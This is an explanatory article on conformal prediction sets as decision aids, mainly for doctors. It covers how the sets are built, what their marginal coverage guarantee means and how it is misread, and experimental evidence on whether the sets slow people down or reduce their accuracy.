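# How prediction sets can worsen human decisions: slower choices, misread coverage guarantees and models weaker than their users

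## What is a prediction set, and what does it leave the person to decide?

A prediction set is a list of possible answers that a statistical model gives for one case instead of a single best guess. The list usually comes with a stated rate, such as 90%, at which lists made the same way contain the right answer. Researchers have proposed prediction sets as an aid for people who make the final decision themselves, especially doctors, and since about 2022 they have run experiments to test whether people decide better with them.

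Suppose a dermatologist uploads a photograph of a skin lesion. A conventional program returns "basal cell carcinoma, 0.51". A program built to give prediction sets returns three names, basal cell carcinoma, squamous cell carcinoma and seborrheic keratosis, labelled "90% coverage". Lu, Lemay and colleagues (2021) give this example in *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging* and note that doctors already reason with lists like this when they draw up a differential diagnosis. The first two conditions are cancers and the third is a harmless growth, so the dermatologist still has most of the decision to make. The 90% is an average over many patients, so it doesn't guarantee anything about this one.

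### From softmax scores to a list

The model behind the list is a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new cases into a fixed set of labels. Its last layer produces a number z_i for each label i. The softmax function then divides e^(z_i) by the sum of e^(z_j) over all labels j, which gives positive scores that sum to one. These scores look like probabilities, but softmax doesn't ensure that they match real frequencies. A classifier is "calibrated" if its scores do match, so that, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with a score of 0.8 are right.

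Many classifiers are not calibrated. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) compared a small early image network with a 110-layer one. The larger network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. They suggest, without claiming to have shown causation, that this overconfidence comes from training. Once a large network gets nearly every training example right, it can still lower its training loss by raising its confidence, and the extra confidence is not justified on new cases.

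Newer networks are not always overconfident. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that several recent image models were *under*confident on familiar photographs, and that unfamiliar or corrupted images raised their confidence relative to their accuracy. This pattern did not fully carry over to the four medical image collections they tested. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks, including mammograms and chest X-rays. They report that models that started from a large pretrained network were better calibrated than models trained from scratch. Overconfidence is therefore still a risk, but it can no longer be assumed. A dermatologist looking at the figure 0.51 cannot tell whether it is too high or too low, or by how much.

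Conformal prediction works around the problem by using softmax scores only as a rough guide and checking them against cases with known answers. The usual version, split conformal prediction, takes four steps, which Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set out as follows:

1. Hold back n labelled cases that the classifier never saw in training. These form the calibration set.
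2. Give each of them a score, 1 minus the softmax of its true label. A high score means that the model gave the right answer little weight.
3. Choose a tolerable error rate α, sort the scores from low to high, and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold. The half-brackets mean "round up".
4. For a new case, compute 1 minus the softmax for every possible label, and list each label whose score is at or below the threshold.

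With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.10, the position in step 3 is 100 × 0.90 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Say that this score is 0.80. A label then enters the list whenever its softmax is at least 0.20. Here is what happens to two patients in a task with four possible conditions:

| Condition | Patient 1: softmax | Patient 1: score | Patient 2: softmax | Patient 2: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
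| A | 0.92 | **0.08** | 0.45 | **0.55** |
| B | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.30 | **0.70** |
| C | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.21 | **0.79** |
| D | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

The scores in bold clear the threshold, so the first patient gets a list of one condition and the second a list of three. A longer list signals that the model is less certain.

A list can also be empty, though not in this example, because with four labels the top one always has a softmax of at least 0.25. If a better classifier had lowered the threshold to 0.40, a label would need a softmax of at least 0.60 to enter, and the second patient's list would be empty. An empty list always omits the true label, so a system can show the person all the labels instead.

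The score in step 2 is the simplest option. A common alternative, adaptive prediction sets, ranks the labels from most to least likely and adds up their softmax values, up to and including the true label's. In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) call the choice of score the most important decision in the procedure, because the coverage guarantee holds for any score but the usefulness of the lists depends on which score is used.

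### The guarantee and its one assumption

The guarantee, called marginal coverage, is P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α, where X is a new case, Y is its true label and C(X) is the prediction set. This means that the set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α, on average over cases.

The guarantee follows from ranking the 99 calibration scores together with the score that the new patient's true condition would receive. If the new patient is the same sort of case as the other 99, the new score is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 100, leaving ties aside. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case it is no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score and the true condition makes the list. Without ties, coverage also cannot exceed 1 − α + 1/(n+1), which is 91% here, so the method overshoots its target by at most one percentage point. With fewer than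 nine calibration cases, though, it can guarantee 90% coverage only by listing every label.

"The same sort of case" means, precisely, that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, so every order in which they could appear is equally likely. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable, and so are patients picked at random, without repeats, from a single hospital's records. The argument relies only on exchangeability, so it holds even if the classifier is badly trained or wrong.

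Exchangeability can easily fail in a hospital. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) trained networks to spot tumour tissue in slides from three medical centres. The prediction sets reached their target coverage on held-out slides from those centres but fell short on slides from two others. Changing only the mix of healthy and diseased samples also broke the guarantee, and that change is easier to overlook because each image still looks familiar. Recalibrating with 1,000 images from the new centres restored coverage, but every new site would need its own calibration set.

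Even when the coverage guarantee holds, the lists may not be useful. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the scores were random noise, the method would still reach 90% coverage by listing a large random sample of the labels. Mehrtens and colleagues give a starker example, a yes-or-no diagnosis with 90% coverage. One system could give a single correct answer for 80% of patients, a single wrong answer for 10%, and "yes or no" for the remaining 10%. Another could give "yes or no" for 90% and a single wrong answer for the rest. Both meet the guarantee, but the second is worthless because it never narrows the diagnosis correctly.

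### Two rival displays

A designer could use the same classifier to show people something simpler, such as a top-k list, which always contains the model's k highest-ranked labels. A top-3 list would show three conditions for both patients in the table, even though the model assigns a very high probability to one condition for the first patient. The designer also cannot set the error rate in advance and has to measure it after choosing k.

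*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) compared top-3 lists with conformal lists in a randomised trial, with their coverage set to be about equal. In a task with 20 kinds of everyday object photographed from awkward angles, top-3 lists contained the correct label 95.0% of the time. Conformal lists contained it 94.1% of the time, with an average of 1.68 labels. In all three of the trial's tasks, with 50 people in each group, people were more accurate with conformal lists than with top-3 lists or no help. The gain over top-3 lists could come from the shorter lists or from the information that set size gives, and the main comparison does not separate the two.

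The other alternative to a prediction set is a single answer with a probability attached, and this comparison is less one-sided. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that a calibrated probability is easy to act on when some mistakes are worse than others. A doctor can decide to refer every patient whose chance of melanoma exceeds a modest threshold, even when a harmless condition is more likely. For an ideal decision-maker who knows only what the model knows, calibrated probabilities for all the labels would be the best information available, and a prediction set could add nothing to them. But the data needed for full calibration grow exponentially with the number of labels. Conformal prediction needs much less data but provides less information. A single diagnosis with an unreliable probability of 0.51, however, leaves out the other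 cancer that the dermatologist ought to consider.

### What the person still has to do

A prediction set does not rank its members. Suppose a third patient has softmax values of 0.56, 0.22, 0.21 and 0.01. The set is A, B and C, the same as for the second patient, although the model now favours A far more strongly. A designer can print the scores next to the names, as Lu and colleagues do in their example, but the set was built because those scores are unreliable. Cresswell and colleagues withheld both the scores and the model's ordering from participants. Some clinicians would rather not see the scores anyway. One of the four whom Lu and colleagues interviewed told them, "Don't overwhelm the radiologist with 83% or 87%".

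So the person must choose, and the list does not determine how. Hullman and colleagues describe two broad habits. Some people form their own judgment first and then check whether it is on the list. Others start from the list and consider only what is on it. These habits can lead to different answers from the same list, and they expose the person to different errors when the correct answer is not on it. Some uses don't require picking one name. Before giving a stroke patient a clot-dissolving drug, a doctor mainly needs to rule out bleeding in the brain, so the doctor checks whether bleeding is on the list.

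In a free-choice system, the person may answer with a label outside the set, while in a forced-choice system the answer must come from the set. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) call these the lenient and strict versions in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*. (Psychologists also use "forced choice" for any task in which people must give some answer. Cresswell and colleagues use it in that sense, but their participants could pick any label, so their system was free-choice in the sense used here.) Under forced choice, the person is always wrong when the set omits the true label, so nobody can be right more often than the sets contain it. In exchange, the designer can use α to control how often the system misleads people. Under free choice, a person who knows better can reject a set that omits the true label, but the result then depends on how well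 people judge when to answer outside the set.

The usual goal of such systems is complementarity, meaning that the person and the model together do better than either alone. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) gives the standard formal condition: the team's average loss must be strictly lower than that of either the person alone or the model alone. With prediction sets, "the model alone" means the classifier's single top label, because a list of labels is not itself an answer.

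Many helpful systems fail this test. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) collected earlier studies of people working with a model that explained its advice. In one, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the model alone 87.0%, and the two together 74.6%. The advice made people much more accurate, but the model alone was more accurate still. When Bansal and colleagues ran their own studies with a model about as accurate as its users, the teams beat both the people alone and the model alone in every condition.

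In the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, people given conformal lists did better on object photographs than both unaided people and the model's top answer. When the task was to name the emotion in online comments, the lists raised people's accuracy to 59.1%, but the model's top answer was right 67.2% of the time. The lists therefore helped people judge emotions without achieving complementarity, which requires the person and the model together to do better than either alone. A system harms its users' decisions only when it leaves them less accurate than they would be unaided, or takes more time or care than the gain justifies.

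Prediction sets might worsen human decisions in three main ways. Reading and weighing a list may slow people down. People may take the coverage figure as a guarantee about the case in front of them. And a capable person may give up a right answer because of a model weaker than they are, especially if people tend to defer to automated advice.

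## Do prediction sets slow people down or overload them?

A prediction set shortens the search for an answer but adds options to check. A dermatologist shown three possible conditions doesn't have to think of every condition that could look like the one in the photograph, but does have to compare all three with the image, including any that would never have come to mind.

A rough calculation shows when a list saves time. Suppose a person takes T seconds to decide alone and r seconds to weigh one listed label. The list has n labels and contains the true one with probability c. If the person reads the whole list, and starts again whenever the true label is missing, the average time with the list is n × r + (1 − c) × T. The list therefore saves time only if n × r is less than c × T. With T = 20, r = 4 and c = 0.9, a list of four labels saves time, but a list of five slows the person down. Even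 a list of two would slow down an expert who could decide alone in five seconds.

Neither assumption always holds for real readers. They may stop at the first label that looks right, which saves time but risks an error, and they may not notice when the true label is missing.

### What theory says about longer lists

In 1952 the British psychologist William Edmund Hick timed people as they pressed the key that matched whichever of up to ten lamps lit up. Their reaction time grew with the logarithm of the number of lamps, n, roughly as a + b × log₂(n + 1), where a and b are constants that depend on the person and the task. Under this rule, known as Hick's law, going from three options to seven adds as much time as going from seven to fifteen.

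Hick's law describes quick, practised responses to signals. Comparing each label on an unfamiliar list with a photograph is slower, and the time probably grows in proportion to n, as in the calculation above. Hick's law therefore probably underestimates how long people take with long prediction sets.

Another worry is that a long list makes people choose badly or give up. Psychologists call this choice overload, and they disagree about how common it is. In the best-known demonstration, from 2000, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a tasting table in a grocery shop. Of the shoppers who stopped, 3% bought a jar when the table held 24 jams, compared with 30% when it held six. Later attempts to reproduce the effect often failed. In *Not the jam study again*, Collins mentions a failed attempt with jam in an upscale German supermarket and others with chocolates and jelly beans.

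Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, pooled 50 experiments with 5,036 people and found that the average effect of offering more options was virtually zero, although results varied a good deal between experiments. Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, pooled 99 results and found a significant overall effect after allowing for the conditions of each experiment. They found that the effect depends on how complex the options are, how hard the decision task is, how unsure people are of their preferences, and what they are trying to achieve. Both findings can hold if large assortments hurt under some conditions and help under others, because the effects would then roughly cancel out in a plain average.

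Research on choice overload doesn't transfer easily to prediction sets. The experiments had people choose what they wanted and measured outcomes such as satisfaction, regret and putting off the choice, whereas a skin lesion has a true diagnosis whatever the doctor prefers. A person without a prediction set also still faces every possible label, so the set reduces the number of options. Choice overload is a reason to hesitate before replacing a single suggestion with a list of 50, but not before giving a list to someone who would otherwise have none.

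In economists' models of rational inattention, getting information takes mental effort, and people acquire only as much as the decision is worth. Economists usually measure this effort by the reduction in entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits. Picking one of 1,000 equally likely labels takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, while picking one of eight takes 3, so a list of eight that contains the true label saves about seven bits. Hullman and colleagues apply the framework to prediction sets in this way, and note that without a list, a rational person might check only a few of the 1,000 labels and accept a less informed answer. A list saves less effort in practice, because anyone who can see that the photograph shows a dog has already ruled out most of the labels.

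Help from a machine can also make people work harder. *Human and Machine* (Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, 2024) models a person with limited attention who receives accurate but sometimes incomplete information from a machine. In the model, the machine always improves overall accuracy, but it can increase the person's effort when they have the least attention to spare, for instance under time pressure or while multitasking. A plausible reason is that someone who would otherwise have guessed now finds the question narrow enough to be worth thinking about.

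*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) argues that a more informative prediction takes more attention to use, so a compressed one can sometimes serve people better. By the same reasoning, a plain list of three possible diagnoses could help a busy doctor more than 20 probabilities, even though the probabilities contain more information.

Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria (2026), in *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search*, study how many suggestions an AI assistant should give a shopper who describes a product to it. A longer list is more likely to include something that suits the shopper well, but going through n suggestions takes effort proportional to log n. The best length depends on this effort and on the effort of describing the product. In one example with 15 relevant features and plausible values for both, the assistant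 should show 15 suggestions.

The model assumes that reading time grows with the logarithm of the list's length, so going from 10 suggestions to 20 adds no more time than going from one to two. If shoppers had to study the suggestions one at a time, the best list would probably be shorter. Still, the model includes the reader's time, which standard conformal prediction leaves out.

Saving effort can also make decisions worse. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, modelled a person who receives advice, chooses how much more to find out, and then acts. They judged only the quality of the final action, not the effort behind it. Advice can lower that quality on average when the world has three possible states, but never when it has only two, such as ill or healthy. In their example, treatment would greatly help a patient in a severe state, slightly help one in a low-risk state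 and harm one in the third and most likely state. Without advice, the doctor finds it worthwhile to run tests. Certain kinds of advice make the doctor confident enough to stop testing, and the treatment decisions get worse.

Chen and colleagues found a further problem when the task is to pick the right label and some labels matter more than others. Advice can draw attention towards a less important label and away from the distinctions with the highest stakes, though only if there are at least four labels. In their model, advice cannot make decisions worse if every correct label is worth the same and attention has the usual entropy cost. Both experiments below paid people the same for every correct label, so they would not reveal this kind of harm even if it were common in medicine, where confusing two harmless rashes is far less serious than missing a melanoma. The model also assumes perfectly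 rational people, and real people may go wrong where it predicts no danger.

### Three tasks against the clock

The most detailed timing data come from the trial by Cresswell and colleagues. One task used object photographs from the ObjectNet collection, and another used online comments from GoEmotions. In the third, based on Few-NERD, people read a sentence from Wikipedia and said what kind of thing a highlighted name referred to, such as an athlete or a political party.

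The researchers randomly assigned each of 450 participants one task and either no list, a top-3 list or a conformal list. Participants practised on 20 examples and then answered 50 questions, or 100 in the photograph task, where each picture stayed on screen for 0.22 seconds. They had no time limit for answering and saw the correct label after every response. Most of their pay was fixed, with a bonus for accuracy.

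To match coverage, the researchers set α for the conformal lists to the top-3 lists' error rate on the calibration set. On new cases, coverage for names was 98.3% with top-3 lists and 98.2% with conformal lists. For emotions, it was 94.4% and 91.8%, which put the conformal lists at a slight disadvantage.

The table gives the differences between groups as Cohen's d, the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread among individuals. A d of 0.5 means the averages are half a standard deviation apart. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the lists made no difference.

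| Task | Possible labels | Average conformal list | Accuracy gain over no list (d) | Accuracy gain over top-3 list (d) | Time compared with no list (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 20 | 1.68 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 faster (p = 0.07) |
| Emotions | 10 | 2.49 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 slower (p = 0.3) |
| Names | 20 | 1.82 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 faster (p = 0.00006) |

All six accuracy gains in the table are statistically significant. Top-3 lists also beat no list for emotions and names, but their gain for objects could easily be due to chance (d = 0.3, p = 0.1).

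The times are less consistent. People with conformal lists had the lowest average time for objects and names, while people with no list were fastest for emotions. The difference was clear only for names, where conformal lists sped people up. People with conformal lists were also faster there than people with top-3 lists, again by 0.9 standard deviations. Top-3 lists did not significantly change the time in any of the three tasks.

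This is good evidence that short conformal lists don't always slow people down, but weaker evidence that they never do. With 50 people in each group, a trial has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.56 standard deviations and will often miss a smaller one, so the slowdown in the emotion task could be real. It would fit the idea that a list saves time by narrowing the search. The conformal lists cut 20 objects or names to fewer than two on average, but cut ten emotions only to about two and a half. The remaining emotions may also be hard to tell apart. For one comment in the experiment, the list offered "admiration", "approval" and "optimism". Three tasks are too few to separate these explanations.

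In the trial, participants took longer on cases for which the model produced larger sets, whether or not they saw the sets. Cases that were hard for the model tended to be hard for participants too, so slower decisions on cases with larger sets don't show that the extra labels slowed people down. A fair test compares people with and without the sets on the same cases. By that measure, the sets saved the most time when they contained a single label.

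To isolate the effect of list length, the researchers ran the emotion task again with 50 new people. They kept the model and the target coverage but changed the settings so that the average list grew from 2.49 labels to 2.77. Accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%, compared with 55.4% for top-3 lists. People did about equally well in both versions when the lists were the same size, but the new settings produced fewer one-label lists, the size with which people were most accurate.

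The result makes sense, but it is weak evidence on its own. The two averages have standard errors of 1.2 and 1.3 percentage points, so the 2.2-point gap between them is only about 1.2 times its own standard error and could easily be due to chance. Cresswell and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance and did not claim that it was statistically significant.

Participants rarely looked beyond the list. Here is how often their answer came from it, compared with the coverage that the researchers told them to expect:

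| Task | Stated coverage | Adoption rate, top-3 list | Adoption rate, conformal list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 94% | 97% | 95% |
| Emotions | 92% | 94% | 92% |
| Names | 98% | 99% | 99% |

With conformal lists, the adoption rate almost matches the stated coverage. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that the varying length may help people see when to trust a list. Part of the pattern has a simpler explanation, since even someone who ignored the lists would choose a label on a top-3 list more often than one on a shorter list. A matching average also doesn't show good judgment in individual cases, because a person could go outside the list 5% of the time but do so in the wrong cases. The adoption rates do show that people largely limited their search to the list, which helps explain how they could read extra labels without taking longer overall.

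### When lists run to dozens of labels

Lists of two or three labels are unlikely to overload anyone. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) tested much longer ones. The study recruited 600 people to label photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 possible labels. One group worked without help. A second saw the model's top answer with its softmax score, a third saw the model's top ten answers with their scores, and a fourth saw a conformal set built for 95% coverage. The conformal set showed no scores but listed the model's higher-ranked labels first.

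All participants could search the 1,000 labels by keyword or by browsing categories. Each person labelled 16 photographs, 12 of them distorted with effects such as blur or frost, and earned a fixed four dollars plus 25 cents for each correct label.

People took about 20 minutes on average to work through the 16 photographs, or some 75 seconds per photograph. Those with top-10 lists or conformal sets took slightly longer than those with a single answer or no help. People with any of the three displays got about ten photographs right, compared with seven for people without help, so the extra time seems worthwhile compared with working alone. The gain over a single answer was much smaller, with an overall accuracy of 66% for conformal sets against 63% for the single answer.

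The small time difference is surprising given how long the sets were. Averaged over the 16 photographs, a conformal set contained about 34 labels, more than three times as many as a top-10 list. If people had considered every label for even two seconds, reading the set would have taken over a minute per photograph. The difference was small partly because people with lists searched less. About 60% of people with a single answer reported browsing the category tree for a better match, compared with 28% of those with conformal sets and 23% of those with top-10 lists. People also probably skipped much of the list. Of the 26 conformal-set users who said they trusted the model's predictions, half mentioned concentrating on the top suggestions.

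If people don't read a long list in full, it can make them less accurate instead of slower. The clearest sign of this comes from the 20 easy, undistorted photographs. The model's top answer was right for all of them, so a conformal set could only add wrong labels to the right one. Half of these sets averaged 2.6 labels and the other half averaged 19.5. People with conformal sets tended to be less accurate on these photographs than people who saw only the top answer or the top ten answers with scores.

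Accuracy changed more on the hard undistorted photographs. People were right 74.2% of the time when the conformal sets averaged 8.0 labels, but only 52.8% of the time when they averaged 51.5. In each group, the sets contained the true label for nine of the ten photographs, so a loss of coverage cannot explain the drop.

*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) models the reader in two simple ways, as an expert verifier who picks the true label whenever it is on the list, and as a random guesser who picks any listed label with equal probability. The verifier would have scored about 90% with both the small and the large sets. The guesser would be right at most one time in eight with eight labels and one time in 51 with 51. Zhang's participants fell between the two. They knew far more than the guesser but, unlike the verifier, did worse on the photographs with longer lists.

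The length of the list probably doesn't explain all of the fall from 74.2% to 52.8%, because the photographs with larger sets were also harder for people without help. Zhang and colleagues measured how far each answer was from the true label by counting steps in the category tree, with a correct answer counting as zero. For people without help, the typical distance rose from 2.44 steps on the photographs with smaller sets to 3.83 on those with larger sets.

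Comparing displays handles this problem better, because every group labelled photographs from the same pool. On the hard photographs with smaller sets, people with conformal sets came closest to the truth, at 1.48 steps away, compared with about 1.8 for people with the other two displays. They were also the most accurate, at 74.2% against 64.5% for top-10 lists and 55.6% for the top answer, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. On the hard photographs with larger sets, all three groups were about equally far from the truth. The loss of the conformal sets' advantage suggests that length does some harm, though less than the raw drop in accuracy implies.

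Many of the mistakes were failures to pick the right label from the list. The true label was on the list for 60% of wrong answers with conformal sets and 80% of those with top-10 lists. This difference doesn't show that top-10 lists are harder to read, since the percentage also depends on how often each kind of list contains the true label. Zhang and colleagues suspect that long lists increase mental load and encourage people to settle for an answer that seems good enough. That is plausible, but they did not measure mental load.

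Across all the undistorted photographs, the type of display made little difference to accuracy, which was 74% with the top answer, 76% with the top ten and 73% with conformal sets, compared with 53% without help. The main advantage of conformal sets was on the hardest distorted photographs, where the model's top answers were usually wrong.

### Time outside the laboratory

Neither experiment set a deadline, so a volunteer who found a list tiring could slow down, skim it or guess. A radiologist with a queue of scans may not be able to slow down, so the same list could lead to more errors instead of longer readings. Boyacı and colleagues predict that a machine's input may demand more mental effort under such time pressure. The experiments recorded how long people took and what they answered, which is limited evidence of how hard they had to think.

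The volunteers also had a reason to hurry, because most of their pay was fixed and finishing sooner raised their hourly rate. They were members of the public, and the tasks needed no professional knowledge. Jessica Hullman, whose laboratory ran the ImageNet study, wrote afterwards that the task was low-stakes and "a little contrived", and that a study of medical decisions would have been preferable. An expert who recognises most cases at a glance has less search time to save, as the calculation at the start of this section showed, but may also need less time to dismiss a wrong label.

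Decision times are especially hard to judge in short sessions, because people speed up quickly as they learn a task. In *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), people compared pairs of social media posts and chose which one a moderator should review first. They averaged 31.7 seconds on the first pair, 21.1 on the second and 13.2 on the fifteenth. An experiment with 16 photographs could end before people settle into a steady pace. Cresswell and colleagues reduced this problem with 20 practice questions and longer tests, but their participants also learned the correct answer after each response. Doctors often wait days for the correct answer or never get it, so they would have less chance to learn when they can safely accept a one-label list without further checks.

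Months of use could change the results in either direction, but neither experiment lasted long enough to test this. People might learn to read lists faster, or they might stop reading beyond the first name.

Asking users whether a list saves time is a poor substitute for timing them. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, ran three studies with 2,691 people on simple tasks such as arithmetic and naming an Olympic medallist. In one study, some participants predicted how long the tasks would take with and without an AI chatbot, and others did the tasks. People expected the chatbot to save 55.7 seconds per task, but the measured saving was 7.5 seconds, which was not statistically significant. On the easier versions of the tasks, the chatbot increased the average time from 60.2 to 70.2 seconds. People accurately predicted how long the tasks would take without the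 chatbot, so the error was specific to their predictions about using it.

Experience with the chatbot didn't correct this. In another of the studies, Yu and colleagues had some people do their first two tasks with the chatbot and others do theirs alone. The first group then chose the chatbot for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% in the second group, and was more inclined to believe that the chatbot saved time.

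Much of the time the chatbot added went into writing the request, which took 48.7 seconds on average. A prediction set appears without a request, so users may not misjudge its time by the same amount. But people also spent 37.6 seconds waiting for and dealing with the chatbot's reply, and a prediction set also takes time to read. If users underestimate that time in the same way, a hospital could adopt a system that slows its doctors even though they report that it saves time.

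### When a list costs time

In the one clear timing result, conformal lists made people faster, so the evidence doesn't support a general claim that prediction sets slow people down. A slowdown is most likely when the person could have answered quickly alone, because the list can then save little search time. It is also likely when the list leaves several labels that are hard to tell apart, or when it omits the true label and the person has to search again. The small, uncertain slowdown in the emotion task fits the case of labels that are hard to tell apart, but no experiment has varied any of these conditions separately while timing people.

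Lists tend to save time when there are many possible labels and the model can often narrow them down to one. The mix of list lengths therefore matters more than the average. A system that gives one label in nine cases and 21 in the tenth has the same average length as a system that always gives three, but its users have almost nothing extra to read in the nine cases. They get the long list only in the tenth case, which is probably hard for them too.

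With dozens of labels, a prediction set can lead people to make more errors while barely changing how long they take. Designers who only time people could then approve a set that users have stopped reading. To catch this, designers would have to measure both time and accuracy, on the same cases with and without the set, and under the deadlines that users will face.

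## What does a coverage guarantee promise, and how is it misread?

A 90% coverage guarantee promises only an average, so coverage can be higher for some kinds of case and lower for others.

Suppose a dermatology clinic sees 1,000 patients, 800 with easy lesions and 200 with hard ones. The prediction sets contain the true diagnosis for 95% of the easy lesions and 70% of the hard ones:

| Lesions | Patients | Coverage | Sets with the true diagnosis | Sets without it |
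|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 800 | 95% | 760 | 40 |
| Hard | 200 | 70% | 140 | 60 |
| All | 1,000 | 90% | 900 | 100 |

Overall coverage is exactly 90%, but that figure is wrong for both groups. A dermatologist who trusts it on a hard lesion overestimates coverage by 20 percentage points, expecting one miss in ten when there are three. On an easy lesion, they underestimate coverage by five points. These errors don't cancel out, because a dermatologist can diagnose most easy lesions without help and relies on the list mainly for the hard ones. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) raises the same worry, that sets could reach 90% coverage by covering only the straightforward cases and be useless to clinicians where uncertainty matters most.

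The gap could be wider. A 90% guarantee allows 100 misses in 1,000 patients, and if all of them fell on the hard lesions, coverage there would be 50%. If a guarantee allows a miss rate of α, coverage for a group that makes up a share δ of all cases can fall as low as 1 − α/δ, or to zero if δ is no larger than α. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25. This is possible if patients under 25 make up no more than 5% of the total.

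Conditional coverage is stronger than marginal coverage. In its strictest form, it requires P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for each possible input x, such as a photograph. A single patient has one true diagnosis, so the set on the screen either contains it or doesn't. The probability refers to all the patients who could have produced exactly the same photograph, who may have different diseases.

### Why no method can guarantee coverage for every case

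A clinic would prefer a method that guarantees 90% coverage for each photograph. Without assumptions about the data, no method can do this and still give useful sets. Vovk (2012) proved this in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, building on work by Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman.

The theorem applies to any method that achieves conditional coverage of 1 − α whatever the distribution of the data, and to inputs that have zero probability of turning up twice, as is practically true of photographs. For almost every such input x, and for every label y, the method must satisfy P(y ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1 − α. At 90% coverage, it must therefore list each label, right or wrong, at least 90% of the time. Adding this up over K labels gives an expected set size of at least (1 − α)K, which is 18 for 20 possible conditions and 900 for the 1,000 labels of ImageNet. If the outcome is a number,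 such as a fall in blood pressure, the expected length of the interval is infinite.

The proof uses a hypothetical world, otherwise identical to ours, in which everyone who could produce one particular photograph has condition D. A calibration set is unlikely to include that photograph, so the method gets the same data in both worlds. To reach 90% coverage for this photograph in the hypothetical world, where D is the only right answer, the method must list D at least 90% of the time. It must therefore list D just as often in the real world. The same argument applies to every other condition.

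In *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026) derive the result from a 1955 theorem about statistical tests. They show that a method with this guarantee cannot produce smaller sets on average than one that ignores the photograph, listing every label 90% of the time and none the other 10%.

The theorem limits what anyone can guarantee, but coverage in a given clinic might still be close to 90% for every kind of lesion. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) points out that the theorem also doesn't affect marginal coverage. Conditional coverage is possible under some assumptions. Tibshirani and colleagues give the example of ordinary linear regression, whose textbook prediction intervals have exact coverage for every input if the relationship is linear and the errors follow a normal distribution with constant spread. Under the weaker assumption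 that similar inputs have similar outcomes, coverage for each input can approach the target as the data grow. Nobody can be sure that either assumption holds for photographs of skin.

Inputs that recur are another exception. If a model used only a patient's sex and age in decades, a clinic could calibrate on past patients with the same values and get a guarantee for each combination, but the model could not use the information in the photograph.

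Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee would be easier to achieve, one of 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a fifth of patients. Raising overall coverage to 98% is a simple way to achieve it. The sets then miss the true answer for at most 2% of patients, so even if every miss fell within one group of that size, at most 10% of the group would be affected. In general, this approach requires overall coverage of 1 − αδ, where α is the miss rate allowed within a group and δ is the smallest share of patients a protected group can have, and it makes the lists longer. Barber and colleagues proved that, for numerical predictions, essentially no method can do better than this if it must protect every group of at least the given size, including groups that nobody would think to define. Coverage for a limited number of groups named in advance is achievable with enough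 data.

### Taking the average as a fact about one patient

The most direct misreading is that a particular patient's set has a 90% chance of containing the right diagnosis. The mistake is easy to make because the figure is correct for a patient picked at random from the clinic's 1,000. Once the dermatologist sees that the lesion is a hard one, the chance is 70%. *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets* (2022) calls the marginal guarantee "easy to confuse" with a conditional one, and compares the risk to the well-known misreadings of p-values and confidence intervals.

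Even specialists sometimes word the guarantee loosely. In *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*, Bellotti and Zhao (2025) describe a patient, John Smith, for whom the method returns diseases B and D at a 95% confidence level. They explain this as "the disease is either B or D with 95% probability", but the guarantee is that 95% of sets made this way contain the patient's disease. Bhattacharyya, Pal and Chakraborti (2025), in *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, state the marginal 90% guarantee correctly and then add that the method "provides a confidence bound for each patient". This is harmless if it means only that each patient gets a separate set whose length reflects the model's uncertainty, but the 90% applies to sets across patients, not to each set individually.

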